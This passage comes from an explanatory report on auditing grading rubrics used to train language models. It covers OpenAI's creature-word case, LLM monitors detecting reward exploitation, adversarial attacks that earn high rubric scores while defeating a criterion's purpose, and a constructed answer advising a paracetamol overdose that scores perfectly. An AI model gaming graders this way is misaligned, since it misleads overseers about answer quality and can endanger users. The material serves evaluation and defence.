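Wang and colleagues also tested whether other language models could detect the exploitation from the training records. A monitor that read a few answers from each sampled step, without comparing steps, flagged no problem in three of the six runs. A favored phrase can look natural in any single answer and become suspicious only when it recurs. Agents that could compare early and late answers found a problem in all six runs, though some misjudged when it began.

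### Creature metaphors in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explains a similar case in a deployed product, in which the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose, whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared almost 80 times as often per response as it did elsewhere.

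OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without the two creature words. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for outputs with the words. If the words had no effect on the reward, this would happen in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the difference. The smallest number of datasets that fits the percentage is 21, with higher scores for the words in 16 of them. Chance would produce 16 or more out of 21 about 1% of the time.

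The creature words also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training the words increased by nearly the same proportion in outputs without those instructions. Many outputs containing the words then entered the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which never offered the Nerdy personality but used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

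OpenAI hasn't published the wording of the reward or said whether it came from a grader with a rubric. A rubric defect is plausible. If a criterion asked for "playful language", mentioning a goblin would be an easy way to meet it, much as using "empower" was in CHERRL. But a grader could also favor whimsical words even if its rubric never mentions them, or a learned reward model could have picked up the preference from its training data. For learned reward models, OpenAI's alignment blog describes a method that searches for the written rubric that best reproduces the model's choices.

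It's also possible that every individual grade was reasonable. OpenAI says one goblin in one answer can be charming, and an answer that contains one may be more playful. The fault is the repetition across thousands of conversations, which a rubric applied to one answer at a time can't penalize, however it is worded.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the words. Because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, a decline in creature words in later models won't show how much each change contributed.

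### What experiments and post-mortems can show

Experiments provide better evidence of cause than a post-mortem like OpenAI's. Wang and colleagues trained a model without the bonus for comparison, and the researchers who tested ProRubric kept the criteria fixed while they changed how the verdicts were combined. OpenAI investigated the fault after it appeared and reports no version of GPT-5.1 trained without the Nerdy reward. Still, the concentration of the words in one personality, the reward's preference for them and the parallel rise during training make a convincing case that the reward contributed. This evidence doesn't explain why the reward favored those words.

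OpenAI thinks the creature words described in the post-mortem reached GPT-5.5 through training on an earlier model's outputs. None of the experiments used a trained model's outputs to train its successor. They used models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, and their reinforcement learning runs lasted a few hundred steps. The experiments may therefore underestimate how long the effects of a bad reward can last.

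Post-mortems, however, tend to cover faults that people notice. Users complained about ChatGPT's odd manner, and anyone with the data could count its mentions of goblins. The medical model in the Scale AI study gave longer answers with more false statements while its rubric scores kept rising, and no single word would have revealed the problem.

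## How to audit a rubric

No single test finds every kind of rubric defect. Rerunning the grader won't expose a missing criterion, and an auditor can't tell from reading the rubric how a particular grader will interpret a word. The eight steps below start with reading because it takes little effort and there is not much point in measuring the reliability of wording that is about to change.

The sore-throat rubric has been the sound version so far, but nobody has audited it. Suppose a developer audits it with answers A and B and a new answer, C. Answer C is 110 words long and meets all five criteria, so it scores 1.00. But it also tells the user to take 2 grams of paracetamol every four hours, or 12 grams a day, which is three times the usual adult maximum.

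### Step 1: read the criteria and rate their importance

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, an auditing framework from Amazon, check five properties of each criterion by a vote of three models:

- It measures a single behavior.
- Its conditions don't contradict each other.
- A grader can judge it from the prompt, the answer and any context supplied.
- It gives concrete conditions for high and low scores.
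- It is clear when the criterion applies.

These checks examine one criterion at a time, so they miss gaps in the rubric and overlaps or conflicts between criteria. An auditor also has to compare the criteria in pairs. Two criteria are duplicates if no answer could meet one and fail the other, and they conflict if no answer could meet both. A rubric with 5 criteria has 10 pairs, and one with 14 has 91, which would take about an hour and a half to check at a minute each.

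For a long rubric, scores can suggest which pairs to read first. Roy and colleagues estimate how many independent things a rubric measures by finding the separate directions in which its scores vary and the share of the variance, p, along each:

effective dimensionality = exp(−Σ p ln p)

An auditor can estimate how many independent qualities a rubric measures from the covariance matrix of its criterion scores. The estimate is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues, after each is divided by their sum to give its share of the variance. Two uncorrelated criteria with equal variance give 2. If their correlation is 0.8, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1 and the estimate is about 1.4. A low estimate doesn't prove that the criteria overlap in wording, because good answers may have both qualities.

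To find missing criteria, someone who knows the subject should list what a good answer needs before looking at the rubric. Several experts should then rate the importance of each criterion without seeing its weight. These ratings matter because the results of automated wording checks barely changed when weights were misplaced in the planted-defect experiment.

In the example, a doctor might notice that no criterion penalizes dangerous advice or covers a sore throat that doesn't clear up. The antibiotics criterion is also slightly ambiguous, since "don't take them unless a doctor agrees" may or may not count as advice against taking them.

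A rubric that passes more of the five checks can still predict human preferences less well. Among the rubric-writing methods that Roy and colleagues compared, AutoRule produced criteria that passed only 2.1 checks on average, but graders using them picked the answer people preferred 68.2% of the time. The first drafts from the researchers' own method passed 4.2 checks, and graders using those picked the preferred answer 65.0% of the time.

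### Step 2: test each criterion with made-up answers

For every criterion, the auditor writes one answer that meets it and one that fails it, keeping everything else the same. Only the verdict on that criterion should change. For important criteria, the auditor also writes a good answer in unexpected wording, which would fail under a rigid criterion, and a bad answer that fits the criterion's wording, which would pass under a hackable one.

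*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents open-source software from RAND that automates part of this work. The software has a model rewrite answers so that they clearly break the rubric, then checks whether the grader detects the violations. For agent tasks, it edits the record of the agent's work, and those edits need supervision. Reviewers had to change at least one message in 14 of the 16 records meant to break a rubric, mainly because the model making the edits had safety restrictions. Three of the four graders then each detected 14 of the 16 violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 detected 11, a difference too small to rank the graders.

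Answers generated to test a rubric can also reveal missing criteria. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes and refines rubrics, asks a model for an answer that satisfies every criterion. A reviewer model that sees the question and the answer, but not the rubric, then lists what the answer is missing. The system also runs a separate search for deliberately bad answers whose flaws the rubric might miss, and a developer could find answer C this way.

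Roy and colleagues measure this weakness by having one model attack each criterion 500 times, trying to earn a high score while defeating the criterion's purpose. A second model grades the answers, and a third checks the high-scoring ones for exploits. The attacks succeeded 46.4% of the time against the first-draft rubrics. Edits such as score caps and clauses about what not to reward cut this to 36.0%, with almost no loss of agreement between graders. The absolute rates are uncertain, because human annotators, by majority vote, confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits that the third model flagged.

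The example rubric needs about 20 short answers, which a model could draft and a person could check in an afternoon. The step is worth the effort, but it finds only the weaknesses that the answers were written to test.

### Step 3: measure rerun variation, then reword and reorder

Next, before rewording the criteria and shuffling their order, the auditor reruns the grader on a sample of real answers to measure how much its scores vary. This step mainly catches ambiguity in the criteria and sensitivity to their order.

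A useless edit to a rubric can look successful if the developer doesn't also rerun the original rubric as a baseline. Roy and colleagues took cases in which a grader had picked the wrong answer and sampled its verdict repeatedly with the same rubric, and about 60% of them came out right. A developer who edited the rubric and retested only the failures could have credited the edit with that improvement. Some of the cases that were right at first would presumably have turned out wrong when retested, but the developer would have missed these.

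RAND's harness automates the reruns and also changes an answer's layout, wording or length while trying to preserve its meaning. On two of the three benchmarks with these tests, the graders did worst when only spacing or indentation changed. On student essays, the lowest result for a paraphrase test was 40%, although even a one-point change on the six-point scale counted as a failure.

Dev, Sloan and colleagues used only about ten answers per test. A grader that passes all ten could still fail 26% of the time, so a perfect score is only weak evidence that the grader is reliable. The harness also doesn't reword the rubric, so the auditor has to do that half of the step.

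The number of grader calls rises quickly with sample size. Running 50 answers five times under each of four wordings takes 1,000 calls if the grader receives the whole rubric, or 5,000 if it receives each of five criteria separately. The test will still miss an error that the grader makes every time.

### Step 4: compare joint and separate grading

This step catches rubric interference, which was common enough in the HealthBench experiments to be worth checking for.

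An audit can compare grading each criterion in a separate call with grading all the criteria in one call. Autorubric, by Rao and Callison-Burch, provides the first method. With three graders and five criteria, separate grading takes 15 calls per answer, while joint grading takes three.

The comparison shows that the verdicts differ but not which one is right. Roy and colleagues tried a milder version, in which the grader either gave an overall preference directly or scored every criterion first. Scoring the criteria first raised accuracy for five of seven rubric sets with DeepSeek-V3 and with Qwen3-32B, but lowered it for five of seven with Kimi K2.5. A developer should therefore test both methods against human labels, using the same grader that will be used in practice. If the methods agree, joint grading is preferable because it takes less compute.

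### Step 5: have people and several graders score a sample

Next, several people and graders from different model families score the same answers independently. The auditor should calculate agreement for each criterion, because an average can hide a failure on one of them. When Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, it classified response length correctly 81% of the time but recognized only 14% of the responses that were too long.

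This step mainly produces a list of disagreements to read. If the text supports both verdicts, the criterion needs rewriting. If one grader overlooked a sentence, that grader is at fault, and if its reply was unreadable, the software may be at fault. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of research reports, two graders disagreed on 27.9% of criteria about critical analysis but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing items or depth, so an auditor with little time could start with criteria that call for judgment.

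It is safer to use models from different families to find disagreements than to have them vote. A panel of Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama-3.1-8B matched 57.1% of the labels on the chatbot conversations, while Gemini alone matched 60.4%. Llama's votes were mostly noise, since it matched only 19.4% on its own.

Human judging takes the most time. Three people judging 50 answers on five criteria give 750 verdicts, which takes more than six hours at half a minute each. Everyone in this step uses the same rubric, so they can all give answer C a perfect score. Anyone who will also give an overall judgment for step 7 should do so before seeing the criteria.

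### Step 6: vary the cutoffs and weights

Recalculating scores from saved verdicts takes almost no compute, so a developer can test other reasonable weights and cutoffs. These include equal weights, each expert's own importance ratings, and cutoffs a little above and below the chosen one. The developer can then report which rankings and rates stay roughly the same.

For any two answers, only the criteria on which they differ can affect the order:

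B's lead over A = (weight that only B earns − weight that only A earns) ÷ total weight

In the example, only B meets the warning criterion (weight 3) and only A meets the length criterion (weight 1), so B leads by (3 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.20. B wins whenever the warning has more weight than length, regardless of the other three weights. This result is robust because few people would rank brevity above an emergency warning.

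Changing the weights won't reveal an overdose that no criterion covers. Answer C meets every criterion that B meets, as well as the length limit, so by the formula C scores higher than B under any set of positive weights.

### Step 7: compare rubric scores with rubric-free judgments

An auditor can ask people or strong graders who haven't seen the rubric to choose the better of two answers, then read the pairs where the rubric strongly disagrees with their choice. A doctor, for example, would immediately reject answer C. This comparison is the best test for missing criteria and for a bad rule for combining verdicts. In the Scale AI training study, it showed that graders without the rubrics mostly preferred the untrained medical model.

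Auditors should repeat the comparison at regular intervals during training, using the same held-out prompts. If the rubric score keeps rising while the rubric-free judgment falls, more training is probably doing harm. Scoring with a second grader is a useful partial check. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small model that gained 0.039 on its rubric according to the grader used in training, but only 0.023 according to another grader. The smaller gain could easily be due to chance. The second grader judged newly generated answers, so the difference between the two gains isn't purely an effect of changing the grader.

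An easier substitute is to assume that a stronger model usually writes better answers. Tkachenko and colleagues subtract the weaker model's pass rate on each criterion from the stronger model's and remove the criterion if the result is below −0.10. They use five answers from the stronger model and three from the weaker, which is very few for judging a single criterion. If every answer had an even chance of passing, a harmless criterion would fall below the threshold about 38% of the time. A low result is therefore a better reason to read a criterion than to delete it.

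Rubric-free judgments can be biased toward fluent writing, and two experts may value different things, so a disagreement with the rubric doesn't show that the rubric is wrong.

### Step 8: keep versions and repeat the audit

Every score needs a record of the rubric version, the grader's exact version, its settings and its raw replies. Without this record, a developer can't tell whether a model improved or the measurement changed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats the record as part of reliability, alongside accuracy, bias and the correlation of errors between graders. The paper's checks include whether the software could read each of the grader's replies and how it handled any it couldn't read.

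Switching the grader model calls for a new audit, even within one model family. Dev, Sloan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations often didn't match the scores it returned on agent tasks, a fault they didn't see in Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. The choice of grader can also change a study's conclusions. Rao and Callison-Burch found a significant difference between two AI research systems when they graded them with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not with Gemini 3 Flash.

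When the grader changes, the developer can repeat steps 3 to 5 on a saved set of answers with human labels. When the graded model changes, the saved answers are less useful because the new model may make mistakes that none of them contain, so steps 2 and 7 need fresh answers. Rerunning a saved set takes little effort, but if developers keep adjusting the rubric to fit it, good results on that set become weak evidence that the rubric works.

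### The repaired example

The table shows what the audit could change. The developer makes the decisions, and another doctor might reasonably make different ones.

| Criterion | Problem found | New wording | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | Unclear whether conditional advice counts | The answer tells the user not to take the leftover antibiotics. "Not unless a doctor agrees" counts; "ask a pharmacist" alone does not. | 4 |
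| Warning | Fails answers that name a different emergency sign | The answer tells the user to seek urgent care for difficulty breathing or for being unable to swallow saliva. Either is enough. | 3 |
| Follow-up | Missing | The answer tells the user to see a doctor if the throat is no better after a stated time of up to a week. | 2 |
| Cause | None | Unchanged | 1 |
| Pain relief | Unclear whether warm drinks count | The answer names at least one way to ease the pain, with or without medicine. | 1 |
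| Length | Too tight once the answer needs follow-up advice | The answer is at most 200 words long, according to a word-counting program. | 1 |
| Dangerous dose | Missing | If the answer recommends more than 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours, its score cannot exceed 0.20. | Cap |

The warning and follow-up criteria could easily overlap, since both require telling the user to get medical help. A test answer with only "see a doctor if it gets worse" should fail both, because it includes neither an emergency sign nor a time for follow-up.

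Suppose that answer B already includes the follow-up advice and the other two don't. The scores become:

| Answer | Original rubric | Repaired rubric |
|---|---|---|
| A (no warning) | 0.70 | 7 ÷ 12 = 0.58 |
| B (190 words) | 0.90 | 12 ÷ 12 = 1.00 |
| C (overdose) | 1.00 | 10 ÷ 12 = 0.83, capped at 0.20 |

Answer C falls from first place to last. Without the cap, the new follow-up criterion would have put C behind B but still well ahead of A.

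With the cap, one wrong verdict can lower an excellent answer's score by 0.80. If the grader wrongly applied the cap to 2% of perfect answers, their average would fall by only 0.016, but each affected answer would get a very low score. The cap also covers just one drug, so it wouldn't penalize an answer that recommended an overdose of ibuprofen. A broader rule against "dangerous advice" would catch that answer, but it would be more ambiguous.

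### Do finer criteria make a rubric too rigid?

Some of the repairs make the criteria more specific, and a common objection is that this makes grading more reliable but also more rigid. Graders agree more easily on whether an answer contains a named item, but a good answer that takes another approach loses points. A model trained on such a rubric may learn to include the named items whether or not they help.

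The second half of the objection has good support. The medical models described earlier learned to cover more items while their answers became less suitable. Roy and colleagues also suggest that specific criteria give an attacker a precise target. Their detailed first-draft rubrics were easier to exploit than four broad criteria from the AgentEval method (46.4% against 33.0%).

Splitting a rubric into more criteria may not make it more reliable. AgentEval's four broad criteria had the highest agreement between graders, and their results changed least when the researchers paraphrased the criteria. A set of 20 criteria from Auto-Rubric had the lowest agreement, though only 3% of them applied to a typical prompt, which may have left graders guessing. The sets differ in subject as well as detail, so this doesn't show that broad criteria are more reliable.

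The number of criteria and the clarity of each are separate choices. Tkachenko and colleagues want the fewest criteria that still distinguish good answers from bad ones, because each extra one adds grading errors and review work. A clear criterion can also be flexible if it describes what the user needs to learn and lists acceptable alternatives, as the repaired warning does. The unexpectedly worded answers from step 2 test whether it is flexible enough. For qualities that are hard to reduce to a checklist, such as whether advice suits the person asking, one broad criterion may be worth some loss of agreement. Adding such a criterion reversed part of the damage in the ProRubric experiments.

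### Letting graders answer "cannot assess"

Sometimes neither "met" nor "unmet" is a fair verdict. Suppose an answer meets the other four criteria of the original rubric and tells the user to seek urgent care for "the danger signs in this leaflet", but the grader can't open the link to the leaflet and so can't tell whether it lists difficulty breathing.

Allowing "cannot assess" avoids a guess that would look just like a confident verdict. It is particularly useful in an audit, because a criterion that often gets this verdict probably depends on information the grader doesn't have. Rao and Callison-Burch build the option into Autorubric, with four settings for how it affects the score: skip, zero, partial and fail. The choice matters a great deal for the answer with the leaflet:

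| Treatment of the warning criterion | Score |
|---|---|
| Leave it out of the total | 7 ÷ 7 = 1.00 |
| Give half credit | 8.5 ÷ 10 = 0.85 |
| Give no credit | 7 ÷ 10 = 0.70 |

In their benchmark runs, Rao and Callison-Burch usually left a criterion out of the score when the grader could not check it. An answer with an uncheckable warning then gets the same score as a perfect one, and in training this would reward a model for writing answers that are hard to check. It also means that models are scored out of different totals, which makes them harder to compare.

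There is little direct evidence that abstaining improves grades. Rao and Callison-Burch removed other features of their program one at a time to measure their effects, but not abstention. Higher agreement on the remaining verdicts wouldn't prove an improvement either, since a grader that skips hard cases will look more accurate on the rest. It is probably safest to let the grader abstain, report how often it does so on each criterion, and send those cases to a person. Where human review is impossible, as in most training runs, giving no credit when the grader abstains at least doesn't reward vagueness.

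### What official guidance covers

The most relevant official document is *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network includes bodies from nine countries and the European Union, and this is its first guidance of the kind, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute. *Best Practice* is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, and it doesn't cover building new evaluations or testing agents.

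| Step | What the network advises |
|---|---|
| 1. Reading | Inspect test items where possible; refine rubrics on early outputs if necessary |
| 2. Made-up answers | Nothing specific |
| 3. Reruns and rewording | Run several trials per item; nothing on rewording rubrics |
| 4. Joint and separate grading | Nothing specific |
| 5. People and several graders | Validate the grader against people on a representative sample; consider several graders or rubrics |
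| 6. Cutoffs and weights | Document how scores are combined; nothing on varying the weights |
| 7. Rubric-free judgments | Nothing specific |
| 8. Versions | Label versions and keep the grader's logs; nothing on when to repeat an audit |

The steps without official backing rest on the experiments in the earlier sections. The advice on human validation doesn't specify whether the people checking the grader should use the rubric. If they do, they can confirm that the grader applies it properly but may never notice what the rubric lacks.

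The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends that evaluators adjust their methods on roughly 70% to 80% of items and report results on the rest. For any rubric repair, this means testing the new wording on answers that were not used in rewriting it.

The US guidance, NIST AI 800-2, still appears to be a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public version on January 30, 2026, as voluntary guidance, with comments due by March 31. The network's document still linked to that draft in July, and the list of news from NIST's AI center in early December didn't include a final version, though that list is incomplete.

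According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft covers sensitivity to prompt wording and treats the number of trials per item mainly as a balance between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and use five per task themselves. They also found that grading errors in a customer-service benchmark had made AI agents look overconfident. After they removed the tasks with known errors, nearly every agent's predictability score improved.
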